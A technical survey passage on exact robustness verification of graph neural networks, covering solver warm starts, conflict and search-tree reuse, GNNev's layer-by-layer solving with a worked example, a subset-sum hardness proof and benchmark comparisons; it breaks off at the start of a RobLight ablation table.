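Gurobi can reuse much more for a linear program than for a mixed-integer one. An optimal solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the feasible region, and a basis records which constraints and variable bounds meet there. After a small change, the simplex algorithm can often start from the old basis and reach the new optimum in a few steps. Gurobi lists which changes allow this:

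| Change to the linear program | Old basis usable? | Example in a GNN encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Yes | Require at least three edge changes |
| Change a right-hand side | Yes | Raise the budget Δ |
| Change a variable's bound | Yes | Make an edge fragile by letting p_uv reach 1 |
| Change the objective | Yes | Minimise the margin over another rival class |
| Change a coefficient in a constraint | Generally no | Retrain the network |

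Bound tightening complicates the second and third rows. The tightened big-M constants depend on the budget and the fragile edges, so raising Δ changes many coefficients as well as one right-hand side. A verifier can avoid this by computing the bounds for the largest budget it plans to test. Those bounds are also valid for smaller budgets, but they are looser than necessary in the early queries.

GNN encodings have binary variables, however, and for these problems Gurobi keeps far less. Within a single search, it can reuse bases throughout, because fixing an edge changes only a variable's bound. Between searches, Gurobi's *Warm Start Options* describes one kind of warm start for mixed-integer problems and for non-convex quadratic problems such as GNNev's encoding of mean aggregation: starting from a complete or partial solution. If the program modifies a model and solves it again, Gurobi tries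 the previous solution automatically. The page lists no way to keep cuts or the search tree.

Gurobi's staff have confirmed this on user forums. In the thread *Reuse a previously optimized model for warm start*, a user had passed an optimal solution back to the solver and found that the second run took longer than the first. Staff replied that any change to the model resets the solving process, and that Gurobi uses the previous solution only as a starting point and still has to prove that nothing better exists. In a 2015 thread, *MIP Start and relaxation*, Gurobi co-founder Ed Rothberg wrote that Gurobi always solves the first relaxation again after a change to a mixed-integer model.

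An old solution is of little use for proving robustness. If GNNev's constraints are infeasible at Δ = 2, there is no solution to pass to the query at Δ = 3. Hojny and colleagues minimise the margin instead, so the original graph is always a feasible solution, as is the worst graph found under the previous budget. These solutions give the solver an upper bound on the smallest margin, but proving robustness requires a lower bound. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, tried Gurobi's warm start on ordinary neural networks and found the speedup insignificant.

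### What SCIP keeps

SCIP's programming interface gives the user more control over what is kept. In *scip_solve.h*, Achterberg, Berthold and colleagues document one function that discards everything except the original problem and another that discards the search tree but keeps statistics and the results of the initial simplification.

SCIP can also keep the search tree, using a reoptimisation mode that goes back to *Reoptimization Techniques for MIP Solvers* (2015). It stores the subproblems at which the previous search ended and starts the next search from them. According to SCIP's *How to use reoptimization*, each new problem may have a different objective, a smaller set of solutions, or both. Lowering the budget fits this rule, and so does trying another rival class if the verifier minimises the margin. Raising the budget doesn't, because a subproblem that was infeasible at Δ = 2 may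 contain an attack at Δ = 3.

The user must switch the mode on before the first problem, and SCIP then turns off several techniques that normally speed up the search. Some of these discard solutions because they can't improve on the best one so far, which may no longer be true under a new objective. SCIP also starts from scratch if the stored tree is too large or the objective has changed too much. Switching to another rival might count as too large a change, since it replaces one of the only two scores in the margin. The parameter list in SCIP++ includes options for reusing cuts from the start of the search and for reusing branching statistics when the objective has changed only slightly.

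### Reusing solutions and statistics as hints

A solver can reuse information from an earlier query as a hint, even when the new constraints invalidate that query's proofs. A bad hint may slow the search, but it can't make the answer wrong, because the solver checks every solution and proves every bound for the new problem.

A 2023 competition tested how much this helps by asking entrants to solve series of similar mixed-integer problems (Bolusani, Besançon and colleagues, 2023, *The MIP Workshop 2023 Computational Competition on Reoptimization*). It had 15 series of 50 problems each, from sources such as hydroelectric planning, supply chains and vaccine allocation. The winning entry, described in *Progressively Strengthening and Tuning MIP Solvers for Reoptimization* (Patel, 2023), ran on SCIP.

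Passing on earlier solutions as hints improved Patel's score, which combines running time with the remaining gap between the bounds, by an average of only 1.6%. The effect ranged from a 28% improvement to an 11% loss across series. In one series where only right-hand sides changed, as they do when a budget grows, SCIP couldn't turn any of the hints into a valid solution. In two other series of that kind, it always found a valid solution from the hints, and the score improved by 2 to 3%.

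Patel also reused pseudocosts, which estimate how much the objective will change when the solver branches on a given variable. SCIP normally treats an estimate as reliable after five observations. Patel reset the count to at most four, so that the solver could start from the old estimates but new observations could soon correct them. For a GNN, pseudocosts would indicate which edges most influenced the margin in the previous query, and these edges may well matter at the next budget too.

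### How queries about a GNN are related

The table lists the changes that come up most often in GNN verification. It assumes that everything else stays the same.

| New query | Earlier proofs and conflicts | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget, fewer fragile edges or narrower attribute intervals | All stay valid | Valid if still admissible |
| Larger budget | Valid if they didn't use the old budget | All stay valid |
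| More fragile edges | Valid if they didn't rely on the new edges being fixed | All stay valid |
| Another rival class | Valid if they didn't use the old objective | Still admissible, but the new rival's score needs checking |
| Another target node | Valid for shared nodes if they didn't use the old objective | Still admissible, but the new target's class needs checking |
| Retrained weights | Invalid, except for facts about the budget alone | Still admissible, but the new network must classify the graph |

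Encoding a network one layer at a time also belongs in the first row, since each layer only adds variables and constraints.

A proof of robustness doesn't extend to a larger budget, but the verifier can still use it there. If a node is robust at Δ = 4, any attack at Δ = 5 must use exactly five changes, so the verifier can add that as a constraint. This removes little work, since with 30 fragile edges, 82% of the graphs with at most five changes have exactly five, and the new query must still cover them.

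The same reasoning saves more work when the fragile set grows. Suppose a node is robust at Δ = 5 with 30 fragile edges and the verifier adds a 31st. Any new attack must change that edge, so the verifier can fix its binary variable at 1. This leaves at most four changes for the other edges, so only 31,931 of the 206,368 admissible graphs, or about 15%, remain to be checked.

Changing the rival class does not change the admissible graphs or the network's values on them, so all the bounds on hidden values carry over in both directions. If the verifier has proved that class 3 never scores as high as the predicted class, it can add that inequality to the query for class 4. Under the strong objective, the series of queries ends as soon as the verifier finds an attack for any rival class.

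The neighbourhoods of different target nodes may overlap. The bounds on node v's vector after layer k depend on the nodes within k steps of v, whichever node is the target, so if all targets share the same budgets and fragile edges, a verifier can compute these bounds once for the whole graph. It can also reuse attacks. Running the network once on an attacked graph gives the new class of every node, which may show that the same change flips several other targets.

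### Inheriting conflicts in ordinary networks

For networks without a graph, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, have turned the rule about added constraints into a working method. They write a query as a pair (X, Y) and ask whether some input x in X has an output f(x) in Y, where Y contains the undesired outputs. A query (X_2, Y_2) is a refinement of (X_1, Y_1) if both concern the same network and

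X_2 ⊆ X_1 and Y_2 ⊆ Y_1

Every conflict from the first query then holds in the second. If the second query had a solution with a combination of ReLU states that a conflict forbids, the same input would also solve the first query with that combination, which that conflict rules out.

Elsaleh and colleagues extended Marabou to reuse conflicts between queries. Whenever Marabou proves a subproblem infeasible, it stores the ReLU decisions that led there as a conflict. For a later query, it loads the conflicts that the query can inherit into a SAT solver. In each subproblem, after computing the usual bounds, Marabou passes the current ReLU decisions to the SAT solver as assumptions. If they violate an inherited conflict, Marabou discards the subproblem. Otherwise, the SAT solver may deduce that other ReLUs must be active or inactive, which tightens the bounds.

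They compared this with a version of Marabou that solves every query independently, on three tasks:

| Task | Cases | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, handwritten digits | 1,000 inputs | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved |
| Splitting the input region, spacecraft docking | 491 queries | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved |
| Explaining predictions, traffic signs | 70 inputs | 848.5 features | 844.2 features |

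The first task uses binary search to find the largest perturbation that leaves the class unchanged. A smaller perturbation refines a larger one, so each query reuses conflicts only from queries with larger perturbations. The average time fell by a factor of 1.35, though more than 800 of the 1,000 inputs remained unsolved within the time limit.

In the second task, Marabou splits a query's input region in half whenever it runs out of time. Both halves are refinements of the original query, so Marabou can reuse everything it learned in the unfinished attempt. That reuse gave the largest speedup, a factor of 1.92. The figure excludes 189 easier queries that needed no splitting and so had nothing to reuse.

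The third task is to find a small set of input features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. Reusing conflicts made the sets only 0.5% smaller on average, although the solver found small sets sooner. Elsaleh and colleagues began with 1,000 inputs, but only 70 produced conflicts that a later query could reuse.

In the second task, inherited conflicts discarded a subproblem or fixed a ReLU only 1.7 times per query on average, which seems few given that the running time halved. One such step early in a search can save a lot of work. But Elsaleh and colleagues also added push and pop to Marabou, which avoids re-encoding the network for each query, and they don't report how much time that saves. Their conflicts are longer than necessary, because each includes every decision on the path to the subproblem, even those that didn't contribute to the contradiction.

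The experiments used ordinary networks, not GNNs, but the proof would also work with edge decisions in place of ReLU decisions. A verifier looking for a node's robustness radius should therefore avoid counting up from Δ = 1, since no query would then be a refinement of an earlier one. With binary search, it might find an attack at Δ = 4, prove robustness at Δ = 2 and then try Δ = 3. The last two queries could both inherit conflicts from the first. But queries with larger budgets are usually harder, and one that quickly finds an attack produces few conflicts to inherit.

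### Reusing the search tree after the weights change

A solver can reuse a search tree even when it can't reuse the conflicts from that search. The tree's leaves, which are the subproblems at the ends of its branches, together cover every possible case, whatever the query. A verifier can therefore start a new query by checking the old leaves again. If it proves them all, the property holds. If it can't settle a leaf, it splits that leaf further. This skips the subproblems higher up in the tree, which were too large to settle the first time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to successive robustness queries on one network.

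The idea comes from IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues for verifying networks whose weights have changed slightly, for example because a developer rounded them to 16 or 8 bits. SMT solvers can't help much here because they reuse lemmas when constraints are added or removed, whereas new weights alter the existing constraints.

In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, verifying the changed network from scratch requires bounds for nine subproblems. Starting from the old leaves reduces this to five, and IVAN reduces it to three by also removing splits that hardly improved the bounds the first time. When it needs new splits, IVAN prioritizes ReLUs whose splits worked well on the original network.

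On image classifiers rounded to 16 bits, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as the same kind of search started from scratch. On classifiers rounded to 8 bits, it was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast. On the aircraft collision networks, it was 3.8 times as fast on average. Hard cases sped up the most, and in the best case the time dropped from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Easy cases often became slightly slower.

Ugare and colleagues then changed every weight at random, by up to a set percentage. The table gives the speedup over a search from scratch, so values below 1 mean that IVAN was slower:

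| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10%, reuse slowed down verification for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

Elsaleh and colleagues also cite a 2025 method for modified networks, *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. It uses the earlier search to estimate which subproblems are most likely to contain a counterexample. Checking those first can save time if the modified network violates the property. If the property holds, the order matters less because the verifier has to cover every case.

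These methods, too, were developed for ordinary networks, and their results may not carry over to GNNs. Retraining a GNN from a new random start would probably change its weights by far more than 10%, and a given ReLU might then play a completely different role. Splits on edges could remain more useful, because "edge 1 stays" has the same meaning in both networks, and an edge that strongly affected the old prediction may also affect the new one.

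## Adding the network's layers one at a time

GNNev uses the safest form of incremental solving, in which each query only adds variables and constraints to the previous one. To verify a target node, it first gives the solver only the network's last layer, then the last two, and so on back to the first. If the solver proves robustness before all the layers have been added, it doesn't have to process the remaining ones, which usually make up most of the encoding.

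### The algorithm step by step

The input is a trained network with K layers, the graph, the target node t, the fragile edges, the budgets and the attribute intervals. GNNev then does the following:

1. It takes the attribute intervals as the first bounds.
2. It goes forward through the layers, from 1 to K. For each layer k, it writes the constraints φ_k, which cover the aggregation, the linear step and the ReLU, and propagates the bounds through them using the tightening rules.
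3. It writes the objective φ_obj, which requires some rival class to score at least as high as the predicted one.
4. It starts a new solver with a formula Φ that contains only φ_obj.
5. It goes backward through the layers, from K to 1. At each stage, it adds φ_k to Φ and calls the solver with the bounds from step 2.
6. If the solver returns "unsat" at any stage, GNNev returns "robust" and stops.
7. If the solver still finds a solution once Φ includes φ_1, GNNev returns "non-robust".

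The verifier computes bounds from the first layer to the last, because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before. It gives the solver the layers' constraints in the opposite order, starting with the last. In the first stage, Φ includes the vectors h^(K−1) of the target and its neighbours but not the constraints that define them. Each entry can therefore take any value within its bounds, even one that no permitted attack could produce.

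The first stage can still prove more than the bounds alone. Suppose a message m is 3 in the original graph and 0 if the attacker deletes an edge. The fraud score is 2m + 1 and the honest score is m + 0.5. Bounding each score separately puts the fraud score between 1 and 7 and the honest score between 0.5 and 3.5. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. The last layer's constraints require both scores to use the same value of m, so the margin (the fraud score minus the honest score) is m + 0.5, which is always at least 0.5.

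### Why an early proof is valid

Let Φ_j be the formula after j stages, so that Φ_1 contains the objective and layer K, and Φ_K contains everything. Each stage adds one layer to the previous formula:

Φ_{j+1} = Φ_j ∧ φ_{K−j}

Any solution of Φ_{j+1} also satisfies Φ_j, because Φ_{j+1} keeps every constraint of Φ_j and adds more. Each stage is therefore a relaxation of the next, and of the full problem Φ_K.

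If an attack exists, it satisfies Φ_K and therefore every earlier formula, so the solver can't return "unsat" at any stage and GNNev returns "non-robust" at the end. If no attack exists, Φ_K has no solution, so the solver returns "unsat" at the last stage or earlier, and GNNev returns "robust". The method is therefore exact as long as the solver is. A solution found before the last stage doesn't prove that an attack exists, since it may not correspond to any admissible graph.

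The argument also requires that the bounds and budgets at each stage don't exclude a real attack. The bounds hold for every admissible graph, so adding them to a formula removes no attack. An early stage includes only some of the fragile edges, so its budget can limit only the number of changes among those. This removes no attack either, because if at most Δ edges change in the whole graph, at most Δ change in any subset of them.

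In their appendix, Liu and colleagues number the stages from the first layer, so the first formula contains φ_1 instead of φ_K. The proof holds in either order because it only uses the fact that constraints accumulate, but the order would greatly affect the running time. Only φ_K connects the class scores to the rest of the network, so if GNNev added it last, no earlier stage could prove anything about the scores that the bounds didn't already show.

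### A worked example

An invented two-layer network has one number per node. In the first layer, each node adds the attributes of its incoming neighbours to its own. In the second, the margin is half the sum of the neighbours' values, minus 0.8. The target has three neighbours, A, B and C, and each of them has one incoming edge from a node further upstream:

| Neighbour | Own attribute | Upstream attribute | Value | Value without the upstream edge |
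|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

The attacker may delete any of the six edges, subject to a global budget but no local budget. In the original graph, the values add up to 6.8 and the margin is 0.5 × 6.8 − 0.8 = 2.6.

With a budget of 1, the attacker can delete any one of the upstream edges, so propagation gives A the interval [1, 2], B the interval [2, 3] and C the interval [1, 1.8]. The first stage contains the last layer, these intervals and the three edges into the target. In its worst case, the edge from B is deleted and A and C are both 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 = 0.2. The margin can't reach 0, so the solver returns "unsat" and GNNev completes the proof without encoding the first layer. The true worst-case margin is 1.1, which occurs when the attacker deletes the edge from B and the other two neighbours keep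 their values.

With a budget of 2, the first stage can delete the edges from A and B and set C to 1. The margin is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the solver reports an attack. This attack is false because C falls to 1 only if the attacker also deletes C's upstream edge, a third deletion that the first stage does not count.

The second stage adds the first layer. For each neighbour, a binary variable q is 1 if the attacker deletes the upstream edge, and p is 1 if the attacker deletes the edge into the target:

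- A = 2 − q_A, B = 3 − q_B and C = 1.8 − 0.8·q_C
- p_A + p_B + p_C + q_A + q_B + q_C ≤ 2

The attacker can now divide the budget in three ways, apart from leaving some of it unused:

| Edges deleted at the target | Edges deleted upstream | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2.8 − 0.8 = 0.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 4.8 − 0.8 = 1.6 |

Every margin is positive, so the solver returns "unsat" and the prediction is robust. With a budget of 3, the attacker can delete all three edges into the target, which lowers the margin to −0.8. Both stages then have solutions, so GNNev returns "non-robust".

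False attacks of this kind come from the global budget. If the attacker instead had a separate local budget of two deletions at the target and one at each neighbour, the solution with a margin of −0.3 would be a real attack. The first stage can also produce false attacks because the intervals bound each entry of a neighbour's vector separately.

### What one stage could pass to the next

The first stage fails at a budget of 2, but it still narrows down the possible attacks. An attack needs a margin of 0 or less, so the remaining values can add up to at most 1.6. B's value is at least 2, so the attacker must delete its edge into the target. A and C each have a value of at least 1, so the attacker must also delete the edge from at least one of them. In the encoding's variables, p_B = 1 and p_A + p_C ≥ 1.

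Both facts still hold in the second stage, where the solver uses them to finish the proof without branching. The two deletions use up the whole budget, so every upstream edge stays. The neighbour that keeps its edge therefore contributes at least 1.8, which is more than 1.6.

In the paper's pseudocode, the solver carries such derived constraints, or cuts, from each call to the next, but Gurobi's documentation lists no way to keep cuts between two solves of a mixed-integer problem. GNNev's solver may therefore have to derive them again. If it does, a task that only the last stage can settle would gain little from the earlier stages, and most of the benefit would come from tasks that end early.

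### Why the early stages are small

For node classification, the last layer computes a vector only for the target, and each earlier layer reaches one step further.

Cora gives a sense of the sizes. Lu and colleagues list its average number of incoming edges as 2.00. In an idealised three-layer case, every node has exactly two incoming edges, no neighbourhoods overlap and the attacker can delete any edge. With 32 entries in each hidden vector and 1,433 attributes per paper, the encoding grows as follows:

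| In the encoding so far | Layer 3 only | Layers 2 and 3 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile edges | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| ReLUs | 0 | 96 | 320 |
| Entries of messages | 32 | 128 | 10,159 |
| Contributions from neighbours | 64 | 256 | 20,318 |

The first stage contains no ReLUs, because the last layer omits them and the ReLUs of layer 2 belong to φ_2. With sum aggregation, the stage's only binary variables are those for the two edges and those that select a rival class. With mean aggregation, each entry of a message also needs a difficult constraint that multiplies the node's degree by the mean, so the number of these constraints grows from 32 in the first stage to 10,159 in the last.

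The count somewhat overstates the difference in work. When the attributes are fixed, each first-layer contribution is a constant times an edge variable, which the solver can simplify quickly. The growth from 2 to 14 fragile edges and from 0 to 320 ReLUs probably affects the search more.

GNNev's times on a two-layer Cora network with sum aggregation suggest that many nodes do not need the full encoding. With a budget of two deletions and the weak objective, GNNev solved 780 of the 2,708 tasks within 0.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to proofs in the first stage. But some of these nodes may have been easy for any method to verify, such as those without incoming edges, which are always robust to deletions.

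Graph classification gains less because every layer covers every node, so the first stage already contains every fragile edge. MUTAG molecules have about 40 directed edges on average, and the networks that Lu and colleagues trained on them have 7 attributes per atom and 16 entries per hidden vector. With deletions only and three layers, the contributions number 40 × 16 = 640 in each of the last two layers and 40 × 7 = 280 in the first:

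| Share of all contributions | Layer 3 only | Layers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, idealised node | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| MUTAG, average molecule | 41% | 82% |

Stopping early on MUTAG would therefore leave out much less of the encoding. Liu and colleagues note only that their method may still reduce the encoding, since it omits whole layers at first. Including every edge in the first stage doesn't prevent false attacks either, because that stage still allows the values from the previous layer to fall to their lower bounds without any deletions.

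### Non-robust cases go through every stage

If a task is non-robust, any real attack satisfies the constraints of every stage. A three-layer network then requires three solver calls, and only the last can confirm that an attack is real. The first two are extra work, although they involve smaller problems and the solver can stop at the first solution it finds.

A verifier could shorten this by testing each solution from an early stage. It would apply the solution's edge changes to the graph, run the network and check the class. In the example with a budget of 3, the first stage might return a solution that deletes all three edges into the target. One run of the network would confirm the attack, and the second stage would be unnecessary. With a budget of 2, the test would reject the false attack, since deleting the edges from A and B gives a true margin of 0.1. If a stage doesn't include every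 fragile edge, the verifier can leave the others unchanged, which uses no budget.

GNNev's algorithm has no such test. RobLight starts each subproblem with a similar one, running the network on the admissible graph closest to the original. According to Lu and colleagues, this test alone settles most non-robust cases quickly.

The table gives GNNev's average times on four-layer networks with incremental solving turned on, using sum aggregation, the strong objective, and global and local budgets of 10. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are smaller graphs, with 183 to 251 nodes.

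| Dataset | Robust, seconds | Non-robust, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10.4 | 25.0 |
| CiteSeer | 12.9 | 26.6 |
| Cornell | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Texas | 1.1 | 19.2 |
| Wisconsin | 8.8 | 30.5 |

Non-robust tasks took longer on every dataset, as expected from the algorithm's design. But Lu and colleagues did not repeat the runs without incremental solving, so the extra stages may account for only part of the gap. Robust nodes may also have smaller neighbourhoods, which would make them faster to verify with any method. Lu and colleagues describe robust cases as easier for mixed-integer solvers in general, but that isn't always so. In their own runs on Cornell, with the same aggregation and objective and with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 combined, GNNev averaged 15.2 seconds on the robust tasks it solved and 14.4 seconds on all the tasks it solved.

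### How much time the stages save

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with a version that gives the solver the complete encoding at once. They used three-layer networks on Cora and CiteSeer, set a budget of two deletions, and treated every existing edge as fragile. Each task was to verify one node on one processor core within 300 seconds.

| Dataset and aggregation | All at once, seconds | In stages, seconds | Time saved |
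|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 9.21 | 7.84 | 15% |
| Cora, max | 20.57 | 19.81 | 4% |
| Cora, mean | 34.88 | 32.06 | 8% |
| CiteSeer, sum | 13.35 | 10.09 | 24% |
| CiteSeer, max | 29.82 | 28.47 | 5% |
| CiteSeer, mean | 17.41 | 15.15 | 13% |

The average time fell in all six cases, but always by less than a quarter. The largest reduction, on CiteSeer with sum aggregation, was about 3.3 seconds per node, or about three hours of processor time for the whole graph.

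Liu and colleagues also counted how many tasks each version finished first, for all tasks and for the robust ones. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the figures for non-robust tasks:

| Dataset and aggregation | Faster in stages, all tasks | Robust tasks | Non-robust tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 64% | 76% | 36% |
| Cora, max | 49% | 56% | 30% |
| Cora, mean | 57% | 78% | 40% |
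| CiteSeer, sum | 75% | 82% | 46% |
| CiteSeer, max | 62% | 69% | 33% |
| CiteSeer, mean | 53% | 82% | 28% |

As one would expect from the algorithm, solving in stages was faster on most robust tasks, including 82% of them on CiteSeer with sum or mean aggregation, and slower on most non-robust ones. For Cora with max aggregation, it was faster on 1,313 tasks overall and slower on 1,383. The gains from robust tasks were smaller there, perhaps because the extra binary variables for each maximum make an unsuccessful stage take longer.

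The average times of non-robust tasks are harder to explain. On CiteSeer with sum aggregation, the published averages imply that these tasks took roughly 23 seconds on average when layers were added in stages and 34 seconds when they were added all at once, even though the staged version was slower on slightly more than half of them. A few slow tasks must have become much faster. Gurobi may have found an attack sooner by starting from an earlier stage's solution, or the extra stages may have improved its search order by luck. With a 300-second limit and fewer than 600 non-robust tasks, a few such cases can noticeably shift the average.

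Another reason the savings are modest is that the all-at-once baseline uses the same tightened bounds. When those bounds already rule out an attack, the solver can detect this as soon as it starts on the full encoding. Adding layers one at a time then mainly saves the time needed to load and simplify the other layers.

The comparison doesn't cover Amazon, Yelp or the molecular datasets. The effect on Amazon is hard to predict. Its nodes have 29 incoming edges on average, so its neighbourhoods grow much faster than Cora's, which should favour starting with the last layer. But each node has only 25 attributes, so each first-layer edge adds far less to the encoding than in Cora. A budget larger than 2 would widen the intervals in the early stages and allow more false attacks, so fewer tasks would end early.

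### Reuse within one task only

GNNev starts a new solver for each task, so it doesn't reuse what it learned about one target node or budget on the next. To compare tools on Cora, Liu and colleagues ran each network on 2,708 nodes with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50, which made 13,540 separate tasks per network. Elsaleh and colleagues, by contrast, reuse conflicts between queries about the same ordinary neural network.

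A verifier could skip some of these tasks without help from the solver, because an attack found at a budget of 2 also works at 5, 10 and 50, and a proof that no attack exists at 50 also holds for every smaller budget.

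## How far exact verification scales

The largest GNNs with published exact verification results have four layers and 32 numbers per node. Up to that size, some tasks take milliseconds and others run out of time. The budget, the number of edges and the choice of tool all affect how long a task takes.

### Why the worst case is hard

Lu and colleagues prove that finding an attack is NP-complete by translating subset sum into a question about robustness. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 11.

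In the translation, the node to be classified has one neighbour for each number, with that number as its attribute. One more neighbour has the target as its attribute, with a minus sign. The attacker may delete any of these edges. If the attributes of the remaining neighbours add up to m, a two-layer network computes the following:

1. The first layer produces ReLU(m) and ReLU(−m).
2. The second layer gives class 1 a constant score of ½. It gives class 2 the sum of the two values from the first layer, which is |m|.

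All attributes are whole numbers, so |m| is either 0 or at least 1, and the network predicts class 1 only if m = 0. In the example, m starts at 3 + 5 + 8 − 11 = 5, so the network predicts class 2. Deleting the edge from 5 makes m = 0 and flips the class, and the remaining numbers, 3 and 8, solve the puzzle because they add up to the target of 11. With a target of 12 there is no solution, so the prediction is robust. Deleting every edge would also make m = 0, so the proof sets the budget one below the number of edges.

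A fast algorithm for finding attacks would therefore solve subset sum, and every other problem in NP, quickly. Deciding whether a node is robust is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete. The same construction works for mean aggregation if we multiply all attributes by n + 1, where n is the length of the list. The mean divides by at most n + 1, so a non-zero total still gives a score of at least 1. In both cases only the graph depends on the puzzle, so the problem is hard even for one fixed network. For max aggregation, the proof uses a network whose vectors get longer as the puzzle grows, which leaves open whether any fixed max network is hard to verify.

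The proof uses unusual instances, in which the subset-sum numbers are very large and the budget grows with the number of neighbours. When the numbers are small, dynamic programming solves subset sum quickly. For any fixed budget Δ, the number of admissible graphs grows polynomially, roughly as the number of fragile edges to the power Δ, though there are often still too many to enumerate. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting how long verification will take on a typical citation network or molecule.

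### The graphs in the tests

Most of the evidence comes from nine datasets. For MUTAG and ENZYMES, the numbers of nodes and edges are averages per graph.

| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes | Directed edges | Edges per node | Attributes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 2,708 | 5,429 | 2.0 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 1 | 3,312 | 4,715 | 1.4 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Cornell | 1 | 183 | 298 | 1.6 | 1,703 | 5 |
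| Texas | 1 | 183 | 325 | 1.8 | 1,703 | 5 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 251 | 515 | 2.1 | 1,703 | 5 |
| Amazon | 1 | 11,944 | 351,216 | 29.4 | 25 | 2 |
| Yelp | 1 | 45,954 | 98,630 | 2.1 | 32 | 2 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 39.6 | 2.2 | 7 | 2 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 32.6 | 124.3 | 3.8 | 3 | 6 |

Apart from Amazon, these graphs are sparse, which favours exact methods.

### The budget

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on networks with three layers, 32 numbers per hidden vector and sum aggregation. The attacker could only delete edges, and both tools tested the weak objective, which checks a single rival class. Each task had one processor core and 300 seconds. Both tools used Gurobi, and SCIP-MPNN ran twice on each task, with plain and with static bounds, so that the faster run could count. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with SCIP-MPNN first and GNNev second:

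| Budget | Cora, of 2,708 | CiteSeer, of 3,312 | MUTAG, of 188 | ENZYMES, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 / 2,708 | 3,308 / 3,312 | 188 / 188 | 572 / 600 |
| 2 | 2,708 / 2,708 | 3,307 / 3,312 | 167 / 185 | 491 / 495 |
| 5 | 2,708 / 2,708 | 3,307 / 3,308 | 106 / 148 | 35 / 152 |
| 10 | 2,706 / 2,708 | 3,307 / 3,308 | 70 / 136 | 20 / 210 |
| 50 | 2,706 / 2,708 | 3,305 / 3,295 | 98 / 136 | 20 / 544 |

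The budget made little difference on the citation networks. GNNev solved the task for every Cora node at every budget, averaging 5 to 8 seconds, while SCIP-MPNN took about 14 seconds. The two were closer on CiteSeer, where GNNev solved ten fewer tasks than SCIP-MPNN at a budget of 50.

ENZYMES is far harder, and GNNev's results there first get worse with the budget and then much better. Splitting them by outcome explains the recovery:

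| Budget | Proved robust | Attack found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 399 | 96 | 105 |
| 5 | 43 | 109 | 448 |
| 10 | 9 | 201 | 390 |
| 50 | 2 | 542 | 56 |

With one deletion, nearly every graph is robust and the proof is short. With 50 deletions out of about 124 edges, nearly every graph has an attack, probably many, so the solver soon finds one. The budgets in between are the hardest, because attacks are rare or absent and there are too many combinations of deletions to rule out quickly. GNNev proved robustness for only two graphs at a budget of 50, so its solved count of 544 doesn't show that it can generally prove robustness at that budget.

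SCIP-MPNN didn't benefit in the same way, although it also used Gurobi. One difference is that GNNev uses Gurobi to find any solution, whereas SCIP-MPNN uses it to minimise the margin, stopping at the first negative value. Liu and colleagues don't say whether this is the reason.

The average times for ENZYMES are easy to misread because they seem to include failures. At a budget of 50, SCIP-MPNN solved 20 graphs, and its published average is 291 seconds, close to the time limit. That average would make sense if it covers the 544 graphs that at least one tool solved and counts each failure as 300 seconds. The 524 failures alone would then contribute 289 seconds.

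At small budgets on ENZYMES, both tools do worse than simple enumeration would. An average graph has at most 7,751 admissible versions at a budget of 2, and running the network on all of them would take about eight seconds at a millisecond each. Both tools averaged more than 100 seconds and left more than 100 graphs unsolved. Constraint solving is more useful when the budget is large and the solver can still discard most of the combinations, as on Cora. With 100 fragile edges and a budget of 10, enumeration would have to check about 19 trillion graphs.

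### A search designed for graphs

RobLight, the verifier by Lu and colleagues, runs its own branch and bound over the fragile edges and applies two fast tests to each subproblem:

1. It leaves all undecided edges as they were in the original graph and runs the network. If the class changes, it has found an attack.
2. It propagates intervals through the layers. If the predicted class outscores every rival whatever happens to the undecided edges, the subproblem contains no attack.

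If neither test gives an answer, RobLight splits the subproblem on an undecided edge. It picks edges close to the target first, because they affect more of the computation. It explores the branch that changes the edge first, since this branch has less budget left and is more likely to contain an attack. Once the budget is used up, only one graph remains, and the first test resolves it. The search is therefore exact, although in the worst case it visits every combination of edges.

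Each subproblem differs from its parent by one edge, so most of the network's values stay the same. RobLight stores the values and bounds, and recomputes only those that the edge can affect. For sum and mean aggregation, it also multiplies by the weights before aggregating, which tightens the bounds and lets several neighbours share one multiplication.

Lu and colleagues switched these features off one at a time. The table gives average seconds on Cora for four-layer networks and a budget of 10, counting only the cases that every version solved:

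| Version | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RobLight | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
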